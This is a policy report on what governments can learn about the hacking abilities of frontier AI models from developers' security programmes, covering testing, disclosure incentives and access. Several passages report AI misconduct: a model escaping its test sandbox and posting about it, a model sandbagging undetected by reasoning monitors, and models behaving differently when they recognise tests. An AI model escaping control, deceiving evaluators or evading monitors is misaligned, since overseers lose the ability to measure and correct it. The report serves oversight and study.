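# What governments can learn about AI cyber risk by joining developers' security programmes

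## What do governments not know about the hacking abilities of AI models?

On 7 April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic announced that it had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it would not release to the public. It is a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and it is unusually good at breaking into computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Under a scheme also called Project Glasswing, Anthropic offered the model for defensive work to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

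Governments run the same operating systems and browsers as everyone else, so the claim concerned them directly, but most of them could not check it. Politico asked eight national cyber security agencies in Europe about their dealings with Anthropic. Only Germany's agency, the BSI, confirmed that it was talking to the company, and it had not been able to test the model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Gizmodo's *European Cyber Agencies Feel Left Out of Anthropic's Spooky AI Party* adds that some of the eight had apparently had a limited preview of an unknown kind. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had, however, tried the model itself.

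This is a case of information asymmetry, in which one party to a decision (the developer) knows relevant facts that the other (the government) does not. How much the asymmetry matters depends on which facts the government lacks.

### A flaw in OpenBSD

One flaw that Mythos Preview found is simple enough to illustrate the basic terms. OpenBSD is an operating system with a reputation for security, used to run firewalls, among other things. When two computers exchange data over the internet, the receiver reports which stretches of data have arrived and the sender keeps a list of the gaps. OpenBSD checked that the end of each reported stretch made sense, but not the start.

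*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, by Anthropic researchers (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), explains how an attacker could use this. The attacker reports a stretch that starts about two billion positions away from the real data. The position numbers are 32 bits long and wrap round like the hours on a clock, so at that distance OpenBSD's comparison wrongly places the start both before the gap and after everything the receiver has acknowledged. OpenBSD then deletes the only gap on its list, tries to attach a new one to the deleted entry, and crashes.

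The coding error is a vulnerability, a flaw that weakens security. The false report is an exploit, a working method of using the flaw. OpenBSD's maintainers had not noticed the error in 27 years, which made it a zero-day, a flaw unknown to those who could fix it. They have since fixed it.

Carlini and colleagues had given the model little more than a request to find a security vulnerability in the program. A thousand such runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and turned up several dozen other findings. An attacker with the same model could type the same request, so developers build safeguards, such as training, filters and monitoring, meant to stop a model from helping with attacks. Anthropic said it needed better safeguards before it could offer models of this class widely.

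### Five things a government may want to know

A government may want to know what a model can do without its safeguards, because someone who stole the model or defeated the safeguards would get roughly those abilities. The developer can measure them directly because it has the unrestricted model. Carlini and colleagues tested Mythos Preview on flaws in the Firefox browser. Anthropic's next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned those flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. An outside body can get its own figures only if the company gives it access.

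Governments need those figures to decide whom to warn and how strongly. The British institute published its results within six days of the announcement, and two days later the government wrote an open letter to business leaders about the heightened risk. *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* (Farrell, 2026) presents this response as unusually fast. Supervisors at the European Central Bank were still gathering information about the model at that point so that they could question banks about their defences, according to Insurance Journal's *ECB to Quiz Bankers About Risks of Anthropic’s New AI Model* (2026). The figures also go out of date. *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, by the commentator Zvi, notes that the institute later found a substantial gap between the early version of the model it had tested and the final one.

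Once a company puts a model on sale, the pressing question is how well its safeguards hold. The developer has most of the evidence, from its own attempts to break the safeguards and from its records of use, but not all of it. Anthropic says that before it launched a later model, Fable 5, it spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards with the US government, the British institute and private testers. Amazon, and reportedly others, then flagged a way round them. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* reports that senior US officials thought the problem dangerous enough to want the model taken down, while Anthropic described a technique that unlocked hacking help in one specific context. In June 2026 the US government acted on its own assessment, issuing an export-control order that required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and a sister model, Mythos 5. In practice this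 disabled both models for all customers (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). So the government took one of the most drastic steps open to it over a problem whose seriousness was disputed and which, as far as public accounts show, it first heard about from another company.

To decide which systems its country should repair first, a cyber security agency would like to know which flaws the model has found in software that the country's hospitals and power stations use. Anthropic knows, as do the contractors who check its findings and the maintainers to whom it reports them, but governments are not automatically told. When Carlini and colleagues wrote, over 99 percent of the flaws were still unpatched, so they withheld the details and conceded that this "makes some of our claims difficult to verify". As a partial remedy they published cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from documents.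 Once Anthropic releases a document, anyone can check it against its hash to confirm that Anthropic had it in April. But an official in April could not use the hash to learn whether the flaw was grave or whether it was in the national payment system. Anthropic has good reason for the secrecy, since attackers could use a list of unpatched flaws to break into systems, and each extra recipient adds to the risk of a leak.

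Governments may also want to know what has already gone wrong. Criminals and foreign states misuse models, and models misbehave in the developer's own tests. The developer's logs are often the best record of both. An earlier version of Mythos escaped its closed test environment and posted details of the escape on public websites. Anthropic chose to disclose the episode, which is why Data Protection Report's *When AI becomes the cyber attacker* (2026) could discuss it. Police and cyber agencies need such facts to warn victims and pursue attackers. Legislators need them to judge whether voluntary disclosure is enough. Thallam (2026) suggests in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* that Congress could set up an incident-reporting regime.

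The more capable models that exist only inside a company are the hardest for an outsider to notice. The International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment that Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with guidance from the nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, states that leading companies have internal systems more capable than those the public can use. In March 2026, for example, Anthropic's researchers wrote publicly that Opus 4.6 was "far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them". This was true of Opus 4.6, but that same month an outside evaluator, METR, was already examining an early version of Mythos Preview. An official who relied on the public statement would have been correctly informed about Opus 4.6 but would have learned nothing about the more capable model that Anthropic already had.

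Early notice of an internal model gives a country time to prepare its defences, and some argue that it determines whether a government can still intervene at all. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that restraint is far easier before training than after it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, which a government can find and monitor, whereas a few chips are enough to run the finished model, and no state can be sure that a rival has deleted every copy. Barnett's case for restraint concerns models that could cause a catastrophe, or help to build one that could, so it does not apply directly to Mythos Preview. His point about timing still applies, because a government that learns of a model on launch day has missed its easiest opportunity to object.

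### What the developer does not know either

Developers do not have complete answers to these five questions either. Bengio and colleagues treat information asymmetries and gaps in scientific understanding as separate obstacles. The asymmetries concern what developers know and mostly keep to themselves, including what data they trained on, what safety problems came up during development, and how the model did in internal evaluations. The scientific gaps concern what nobody can yet do, such as reliably explain why a model produces a given output or predict from tests how it will behave in the world. They point out that closing the scientific gaps would not remove the asymmetries. Both obstacles account for some of what is missing in each of the five kinds of information.

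| What a government wants to know | What the developer knows | What nobody knows |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do without safeguards | Its results in the company's own tests | The most that a better-equipped user could get out of it |
| How well the safeguards hold | The bypasses that its staff and testers have found | Whether an easier bypass exists |
| Which flaws it has found in the country's software | The unpublished findings | How many flaws remain for the next model to find |
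| What incidents have occurred | Failures in its own tests, and the misuse it has detected | How much of the overall rise in attacks is due to AI |
| What more capable models exist inside the company | What it has trained and how it uses it | What the next training run will produce |

A model's test score depends heavily on elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and computing budget to draw out its best performance. Bengio and colleagues cite cases where third parties reportedly got greater hacking ability out of a model than its pre-release tests had measured. They also warn that a model will score too high if its training data included the test questions. Incident reports and threat intelligence rarely provide enough evidence to say confidently that AI made the difference in a real attack. When an attacker runs a freely downloadable model on his own machines, no developer has a record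 of it.

Even the headline count of flaws in April was partly an estimate. Anthropic's contractors had manually reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 percent of them. The figure of over a thousand critical flaws is accurate only if the unreviewed reports turn out the same way. The company had also not set out to build a hacking tool, and Carlini and colleagues say the model's hacking abilities emerged from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. This suggests that a developer may learn what its model can do only after building it.

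Membership of a security programme, or a legal duty to disclose, can at most give a government the information in the middle column. The information in the right-hand column has to come from research, however open companies are. US officials still lacked this information in May, although their government had better access than any other. MeriTalk's *Federal Officials* reports that on 14 May a White House budget official responsible for federal cyber security said they were still working out the full implications of such models.

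### Which part of the government

"The government" is also several organisations with different jobs, and one of them may know what another does not.

- Regulators enforce binding rules. For AI models in the EU this is the European Commission's AI Office.
- Cyber security agencies help the operators of networks to protect them, so the list of unpatched flaws concerns them most. Examples are the BSI, the EU's ENISA and the American CISA.
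- Intelligence agencies, such as the US National Security Agency (NSA), gather secrets and break into other countries' systems as well as defending their own.
- Testing institutes measure what models can do. The best known are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
- Financial supervisors, such as the Bank of England, check that banks could withstand an attack.

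Knowledge of AI models' hacking abilities can spread unevenly among a government's agencies, as it did in the United States in the spring of 2026. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April, although the Defense Department, which oversees the NSA, had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". CAISI was reportedly testing the model. CISA, which helps secure banks and power plants, had received a briefing from Anthropic but no access. It did not get full access until June, and the White House had still not given it clear parameters for using the model, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026).

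CISA's staffing losses may be part of the explanation. It had lost more than a third of its workforce, and Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reports that it never replaced a chief AI officer who left in 2025. But the agencies also have different aims. Defense One says intelligence and military hackers can use such models to speed up their own attacks. An agency that hopes to exploit a zero-day has a reason to keep quiet about it, even though an agency that protects hospitals wants the maintainer to fix it. Giving the first agency access to a model therefore does not guarantee that the second will learn what it finds.

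In Europe, expertise and legal power were split between Britain and the EU. Farrell observes that Britain had the testing institute but no enforcement power behind its response, while the EU had that power. The EU did not yet have access to the model. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that the Commission expected to obtain access, if it needed it, once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

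Financial supervisors had to rely on others for information. The US Treasury and the Federal Reserve called in the heads of major banks the day after Anthropic's announcement, and European finance officials were soon pressing their American counterparts to share information, according to PYMNTS's *Global Finance Chiefs Call for Mythos Information Sharing*. The Next Web's *UK banks get their Mythos briefing within days* reports that the Bank of England arranged to brief banks jointly with the UK Treasury, the financial conduct regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre. But a briefing did not let banks use the model to search their own systems for flaws. On 29 May, more than six weeks after a British government institute had published its tests of the model, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, said that British banks still could not use it. Reuters' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos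 AI model, BoE's Bailey says* reports that he believed Anthropic was willing and that the matter was "somewhat caught up in the process with the U.S. administration". He could not explain why that process differed from one company to another.

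## Why can governments neither find out alone nor rely on what developers say?

A government that wants to know how well a model can hack can run its own tests or ask the company that built it. Outside tests usually make a model look less capable than it is, although a careless test can make it look more capable. The company may overstate or understate its model's ability, because some beliefs about the model help its business and others hurt it. Sometimes the company is also mistaken about its own model.

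### What a failed test proves

When an agency tests a publicly available model, it gets only a lower bound on the model's abilities, meaning that the model can do at least what it did in the test. If the agency asks the model to break into a practice computer and it succeeds, the agency has proof that it can. If the model fails, the task may be beyond it, but the safeguards may also have blocked the attempt, or the agency may have stopped it too early or given the model poor tools. Only the first explanation is reassuring, and the agency may be unable to tell from the outside which one is correct.

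Companies also limit how fast customers can send requests, so an outsider may not manage enough attempts for a statistically meaningful result (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*). The lower bound from outside testing applies only to the model on sale, so an official who uses it to estimate what the company's in-house models can do will guess too low.

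Better access narrows the gap. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three depths:

- With black-box access, testers send prompts and read the answers. A company can make this much more informative by switching off its filters or by supplying a "helpful-only" version, which never had the training to refuse harmful requests.
- Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probability that the model gives to each possible next word. Testers can then estimate how often a rare answer would appear without waiting for it to turn up. They can also train the model further on their own data, which may bring out abilities that prompts leave hidden.
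- White-box access opens all the internals to inspection and alteration.

Companies have reasons to limit outsiders' access to their models. Outsiders can use a model's word probabilities to work out its size and design, and a dishonest tester could use a helpful-only version to carry out a real attack. Charnock and colleagues think companies could manage most of these risks as other industries do, with expiring accounts, audit trails and supervised work on site.

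An agency needs to test the public version as well, because an ordinary customer can do less with it than testers can do with the unrestricted one. The likely error in testing the public version is to overrate its safeguards. Testers who fail to get past them may conclude that they are strong when someone else is about to find a way around them, as Amazon did with Fable 5.

### The price of a thorough attempt

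Elicitation takes money and skill, and most tests skimp on it. Testers usually cap the number of tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) in each attempt. Until late 2025 the cap did little harm, because models tended to get stuck early and extra tokens didn't help.

In March 2026 UK AISI and the security company Irregular reported that this had changed. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, recent models could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers normally allowed. Models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A follow-up, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, estimated the longest hacking tasks that the best models could complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. The estimate was roughly two hours with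 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million.

A government that relied on tests that capped tokens at a low budget would underestimate both how capable the best models are and how fast they are improving. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a cap rules out the longest tasks first, and newer models gain more from extra budget than older ones do. For models released over the previous year, AISI found that the trend at the frontier was about 60 percent steeper at the higher budget.

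An attempt with a budget of 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60. A hundred tasks with ten attempts each would therefore cost around $10,000, which almost any government could afford. But each doubling of the token budget adds only roughly the same amount to the success rate. In AISI's illustration, a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30 percent with 50 million. That is a little over five percentage points per doubling, so the next five points would take another 50 million tokens on every attempt, and the five after that another 100 million. Testers have to stop somewhere, often while the score is still rising. Mythos Preview was still improving at AISI's limit of 100 million tokens.

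A model's test results also depend heavily on its harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions and runs it in a loop. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by other researchers that tested the same model in different harnesses on 89 tasks. The pass rate ranged from about 20 to 80 percent. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a similar finding by METR, that on some tasks better elicitation made far more difference than a newer version of the model. So an agency with a mediocre harness may underrate every model it tests. If it compares its own score for one model with a company's score for another, it may also rank them wrongly.

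Extra budget seems to help attack more than defence. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a larger budget raised scores on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, though the gains varied widely from case to case. It made almost no difference on BOTS v1, where the model has to investigate an attack that has already happened. The models often kept running searches after they had missed the vital clue. If this holds generally, a low-budget test underestimates models more as attackers than as defenders, and so makes the balance between attack and defence look safer than it is. But the comparison covers only two benchmarks, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

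### Too few specialists, too little time

Governments struggle to hire people who can build the harness, design the tasks and interpret the results. Bengio and colleagues list weak technical capacity in public institutions among the main obstacles to managing AI risk. *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025) urged the United States to strengthen its ability and legal authority to evaluate hacking by AI. Less skilled testers usually get less out of a model and so underestimate what it can do.

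A shortage of staff can also push the estimate up. Riegler and colleagues used a group of small models to try to extract harmful content, such as phishing emails and hacking instructions, from two larger ones, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. An automated judge scored 40 percent of the 225 attacks on Claude as successes, and GPT-4o faced the same number of attacks. One of the researchers then read all 90 of the Claude responses scored as successes and found nothing anyone could have used to do harm. The judge had often counted neatly structured refusals as successes. The true rate may not be exactly zero, because the researcher worked alone and kept no record of individual decisions, and three other automated graders put the figure for Claude at between 2 and 12 percent. Even so, an agency with no one free to read the responses would have reported 40 percent, which is far too high.

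In their other experiment, a model with only 1.2 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, found all nine planted software flaws with the help of a hand-built pipeline of conventional security tools. Without the pipeline, it found none that the researchers could confirm by crashing the program. The score describes the model and pipeline together, so an official who took it as a measure of the model alone would be badly misled. Tests can also overstate a model's ability when the practice target is easier than a real one. In September 2025, Withers judged that AI did better in controlled hacking tests than in real operations, though he wrote this before Mythos Preview and the gap may have narrowed.

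Time is often as scarce as staff. Charnock and colleagues report that UK AISI and the research group Apollo had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. With three weeks or less, testers mostly reuse existing tests. They don't have time to build new ones, adapt their tools to the model or repeat runs that went wrong, so they find the obvious weaknesses and miss the rest. More time would also reduce false alarms, since testers could check surprising results before reporting them. But during a long window the developer may keep changing the model, so the results would describe a version that nobody will use and could overstate or understate the risk from the released model.

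### What companies keep to themselves

Company secrecy about training data, internal results and safeguards can lead testers to overrate or underrate a model. They may be unable to tell whether a high score comes from test questions in the training data. If they don't know that hidden instructions told the model to decline certain requests, they may mistake its obedience for inability. Charnock and colleagues also mention developers that report only results obtained with safeguards on, which makes a model look less dangerous than it will be once somebody finds a bypass. OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict its own internal results, but this helps only people who already trust OpenAI.

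A government cannot get round the secrecy by training a comparable model either. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. That cost has grown about three and a half times each year since 2020, and if the trend continues, the largest training runs will cost over a billion dollars by 2027.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information about the most powerful models and access to them. Most governments have no such power and see only what companies agree to show them, which biases their understanding in whichever direction the companies prefer.

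### Reasons to understate and to overstate

Developers' strongest reason to play down a danger is fear of restriction, such as the export-control order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The US government lifted that order on 30 June 2026, after CAISI had tested the safeguards and judged them "extraordinarily strong". During the dispute, Anthropic argued that the flaws in question were relatively simple and that other public models could find them without a bypass. This may well have been true, but Anthropic also had reason to want officials to believe it. Riegler and colleagues observe that nobody had an agreed way to measure how much the bypass had added.

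Anthropic and its Glasswing partners have begun to draft a scale for rating bypasses from 0 to 4, on which a bypass scores zero if a public tool could do the same job with similar effort. The scale would make developers' claims about bypasses easier to check, but a company whose products it will rate is leading the drafting for now.

Competition also discourages thorough testing, because a company that delays a release for more tests may lose customers to a less careful rival. Many victims of an attack would be strangers to the developer, so the developer bears only part of the harm if it underestimates the risk. Bengio and colleagues class this as a market failure, like pollution.

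But developers can also gain from alarming claims. Customers want a powerful tool for finding flaws in their own systems, and investors may see a model too dangerous to sell as proof of a technical lead. Officials are also likely to consult a company that says it has a dangerous capability, which gives the company influence over the rules. Researchers on corporate disclosure call it "AI-washing" when a firm exaggerates its competence in AI. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) argues that generative AI has made impressive claims easy to produce, whether or not a firm can back them up. It cites studies of Chinese markets that found a marked mismatch between companies' claims and their actual activity at rates of 12 to 15 percent. Those studies cover companies in general. A frontier developer has far more real ability to show, but it faces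 similar pressure to please investors.

A company can benefit from convincing officials both that its unrestricted model is very capable and that its safeguards are excellent. Officials should therefore suspect that it is exaggerating the model's abilities and is complacent about the safeguards.

### What silence reveals

A developer that publishes nothing may still reveal information. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate papers, worked out when this happens. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) summarises their finding that if a party can prove any true claim about itself, all its evidence becomes known.

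Suppose the severity of a model's hacking ability is a number from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. The developer knows the number, can prove it at no cost and wants the government to think it is low. If no developer published, the government would assume the average, 50, so every developer below 50 would do better by publishing. Once they have, the silent ones must lie between 50 and 100, and the government assumes 75. Developers between 50 and 75 then have a reason to publish, which raises the estimate for the rest to 87.5. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until every developer below 100 has published and the government takes silence to mean the worst result.

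This argument holds only if everyone knows that the developer has the evidence. If it held, a government would need neither testers nor disclosure laws, because it could assume the worst of any developer that kept quiet.

In 1985 Ronald Dye dropped that assumption. In his version, a developer may have no evidence and no way to prove that it has none. A developer with a bad result can then stay silent and pass for one that never tested.

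In this example, severity still runs from 0 to 100, and a developer has tested its model with probability p. The government knows p but not whether this particular developer has tested. If p is 0.5, then of 1,000 developers, 500 have not tested, and their average severity is 50. Of the 500 that have tested, the 293 with results below 58.6 publish them. The other 207, whose results average 79.3, stay silent. The government cannot tell these 207 from the 500 that have not tested, so it estimates the severity for each of the 707 silent developers as the group's average, 58.6. If a developer's true result is 95, it stays silent and the government judges it to be at 58.6.

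The threshold of 58.6 comes from a condition that has to hold at any p. A developer that has tested will publish only if its result is lower than the government's estimate of a silent developer. The threshold for publishing, t, must therefore equal that estimate. The estimate is the average severity of the silent developers, who comprise a share 1 − p that never tested (average 50) and a share p(1 − t/100) that tested and got a result above t (average halfway between t and 100). So:

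t = [50(1 − p) + p(1 − t/100) × (100 + t)/2] ÷ [(1 − p) + p(1 − t/100)]

Writing u for t/100 and multiplying out reduces this to a quadratic equation:

pu² − 2u + 1 = 0

One of its two solutions is larger than 1 and so lies off the scale. The other is u = (1 − √(1 − p))/p, which means that

t = 100(1 − √(1 − p))/p

| Probability that the developer has tested (p) | Estimate of a silent developer (t) | Silent developers that are hiding a result | Underestimate of a developer at 95 |
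|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51.3 | 5% | 43.7 |
| 0.5 | 58.6 | 29% | 36.4 |
| 0.9 | 76.0 | 68% | 19.0 |
| 0.99 | 90.9 | 90% | 4.1 |

As p rises, "we never tested" becomes a less plausible excuse, and the government thinks worse of anyone who stays silent. Compulsory testing therefore makes silence more informative, even if the law does not require anyone to publish the results. When the government knows that every developer has tested, p is 1 and Dye's version reduces to Grossman and Milgrom's. Developers of harmless models also have a reason to test voluntarily. If a model would have scored 20 but was never tested, the government estimates its score at 58.6, or at 76.0 where testing is common.

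The right value of p depends on the question. A government can be fairly sure that a leading developer has run some hacking tests on a new model, but much less sure that it has tried a budget of 100 million tokens or looked for one particular way round the safeguards. On detailed questions like these, a developer can still hide a bad result by appearing not to have run the test. A rule would have to specify which tests to run, because a general requirement to test would not prevent this.

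### Where the disclosure theory fails

Both versions assume that the developer can prove its result, but often it cannot, as with the unpatched flaws that Carlini and colleagues announced in April. A good score on a safety test is also hard to interpret, because a developer can get one honestly by testing with a small budget and a poor harness. A government that took such scores at face value would reward developers for weak elicitation.

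*Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, finds that most of them do not publicly acknowledge any. It argues that outsiders therefore cannot tell a company that manages its risks quietly from one that does not manage them at all. Companies that do disclose gain little credit and may attract criticism. Unravelling requires an audience that thinks worse of companies that stay silent, and these companies do not seem to face one. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) adds that even sellers who disclose can do so selectively, delay the bad news or bury it in complexity. Silence can also be innocent, as when a company fears that disclosure would help attackers.

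The theory also assumes that the developer wants to seem safe. A developer that wants to seem formidable hides its low results instead of its high ones, and at p = 0.5 it publishes only results above 41.4. If the government thinks it is equally likely to face either kind of developer, its best estimate for a silent one is 50, the same as its initial guess, because some silent developers are hiding high results, others are hiding low ones, and the two groups balance. This holds even if p is 1, so compulsory testing would no longer make silence informative. The government would have to require developers to disclose their results.

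Publishing alarming results does not prove that a company is candid, either. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that when outsiders do not know what a company gains or loses from disclosure, this uncertainty can lead the company to publish unfavourable news systematically.

Finally, Dye's p is fixed, whereas a real developer decides how hard to look for dangers. If knowing about a danger would oblige a company to report it, or cause it trouble in court later, the company has some reason not to run the most worrying tests.

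### What developers miss in their own models

Even an honest company may give a wrong answer. Anthropic had not deliberately trained Mythos Preview to hack, and its usual tests could not show how good at hacking the model had become. Mythos Preview got nearly full marks on most of the hacking benchmarks that Carlini and colleagues used to track progress, so the team had to test it by having it look for unknown flaws in real software. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic was most concerned about the model's ability to combine partial exploits into a complete attack. A company that scored each step separately could miss this ability.

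Government testers also lacked tasks hard enough to show the models' limits. The longest task in AISI's suite of short hacking exercises would take a skilled human 12 hours. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the longest ones almost every time, so AISI could not say how quickly their success rate would fall on longer tasks.

Weak elicitation affects developers' own tests too. Riegler and colleagues stress that a company's own figure is a lower bound, because it reflects only the prompts, harness and budget that the company tried. Developers' published safety frameworks seldom show whether their elicitation is adequate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined one in which the developer promised to use prompt engineering, further training and tools to avoid underestimating a model. The framework offered no evidence that these efforts would match a determined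 attacker's. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that current tests are generally insufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. A developer may therefore honestly report that it found no dangerous ability in a model that has one.

Models may also behave differently when tested. Bengio and colleagues report experiments in which models did worse in evaluations than in other settings, which researchers call sandbagging. If a model sandbagged on hacking tests, its developer would underestimate its hacking ability. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that in trials its new model, GPT-6 Astra, could underperform on purpose without being detected by the company's monitors, which read the model's written reasoning. OpenAI had mostly instructed the model to evade the monitors in these trials, and in other tests Astra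 was less likely than its predecessor to break security rules. The trials therefore suggest that OpenAI would have trouble catching Astra if it underperformed unprompted, but not that it does so.

The evidence that models recognise tests is stronger for tests of behaviour than for tests of capability. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reviews two studies from 2025. In one, by OpenAI and Apollo, models often referred to the test in their written reasoning, and they misbehaved more when the researchers removed that awareness. In the other, an Anthropic model that had shown almost no misbehaviour in tests misbehaved more when researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the testers' realistic set-up largely stopped models from recognising the test environment, but the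 tasks could still reveal that it was a test.

These results matter for cyber risk because a capable model may attack systems that nobody told it to attack. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, suffered an attack that OpenAI traced to its own agents. Anthropic later had an unfinished model that was strongly inclined to take part in a simulation of that attack. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's automated tests had not detected this severe misalignment.

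Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review for Mythos Preview before letting the model work widely as an agent inside the company. According to IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic acknowledged that the most concerning behaviour emerged only after this review, when staff were already using the model under monitoring.

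## What does a government get by joining a developer's security programme?

A government that joins a developer's security programme can use a model that the public cannot use, or can use only with stricter safeguards. It can run the model on its own software to look for flaws. Of the five kinds of information that governments lack, joining helps most with information about flaws in the country's software, mainly those in the government's own systems. It helps much less with the other four.

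### Why defenders go first

The programmes are a form of differential access, in which developers control who may use a model's hacking abilities and aim to help defenders more than attackers. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, coined the term in its May 2025 report *Asymmetry by Design*. The report describes three approaches, which become stricter as a model's abilities become more dangerous. Under "promote access", developers spread low-risk tools as widely as they can. Under "manage access", they control who gets medium-risk tools and favour certain defenders. Under "deny by default", they keep the most dangerous abilities for a few selected defenders.

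A developer that follows this scheme has to choose which defenders get access to its model. IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* recommends choosing them by whether they can use the model securely and how much other people depend on them. These criteria can conflict. For example, a water company may be vital to a city but have almost no security staff.

The 2025 report also proposed small coalitions between AI developers and organisations such as Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) points out that all three became launch partners of Project Glasswing. Ee and Kraprayoon, who worked on the idea at IAPS, think its main benefit is giving defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers get comparable models. That head start may be short, because freely downloadable models have tended to trail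 the best ones by about eight months, according to the paper.

They also admit that restricted access makes a developer's claims harder for outsiders to verify, which gives a government another reason to join.

### How Project Glasswing works

Anthropic began with about 50 partners, many of which had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before the public announcement in April. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for their use of the model. After that, partners would pay $25 per million tokens they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

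On 2 June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries to join Project Glasswing. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the new group included suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications, and each had to meet security requirements before it got access. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It did not publish a list of the new members, but Kyunghyang Shinmun, a South Korean newspaper, reported that they included the Korea Internet and Security Agency (KISA), and Techzine relayed a Financial Times report that they also included NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA.

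A partner starts by giving the model access to its code. Anthropic and its partners built a harness that maps the code, sends several copies of the model to search different parts of it, sorts their findings and drafts reports. Another tool identifies the parts an attacker would be most likely to target, so the model can concentrate on those. The partner's engineers then decide which findings are real and fix those bugs. Anthropic reported in May that Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs this way and rated 400 of them high or critical severity.

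Open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse, needs a different procedure because its maintainers are often volunteers. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. The company or an outside security firm reproduces each suspected flaw, rates its severity again, checks whether a fix already exists and writes the maintainers a detailed report. Maintainers need two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw. By convention, the finder publishes the details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner.

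By 22 May the model had flagged 6,202 flaws in these projects that it considered high or critical in severity. Reviewers had examined 1,752 of them and confirmed that 1,587 were real, but they rated only 1,094, or 62 percent of those examined, as high or critical. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Coopersmith (2026) shared the company's public dashboard with a security mailing list. The dashboard counts flaws of every severity, and showed 1,596 reported and 97 patched.

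Anthropic said the patch count was low partly because the 90 days had barely begun for many flaws and because some maintainers patch without announcing it. Some maintainers had also asked the company to slow down because they could not keep up. The shortage is now of people with the time and skill to verify and repair flaws, so a government that joins without such people may end up with a long list of problems it cannot fix.

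The best-known figure for the whole programme is Anthropic's count of more than 10,000 high or critical flaws by late May. In its update, the company attributes this total to the partners in one place and to the partners and Anthropic together in another, so it is unclear whether the figure includes the 6,202 open-source findings, most of which nobody had yet reviewed. Outsiders cannot check because the partners' findings are mostly secret.

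unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) later reported a larger number, at least 129,000 flaws that some participants told Anthropic they had verified between April and July. Anthropic did not publish how severe these flaws were or how many the participants had fixed, so an official cannot tell whether they are minor or a serious national risk.

### Whom partners may tell

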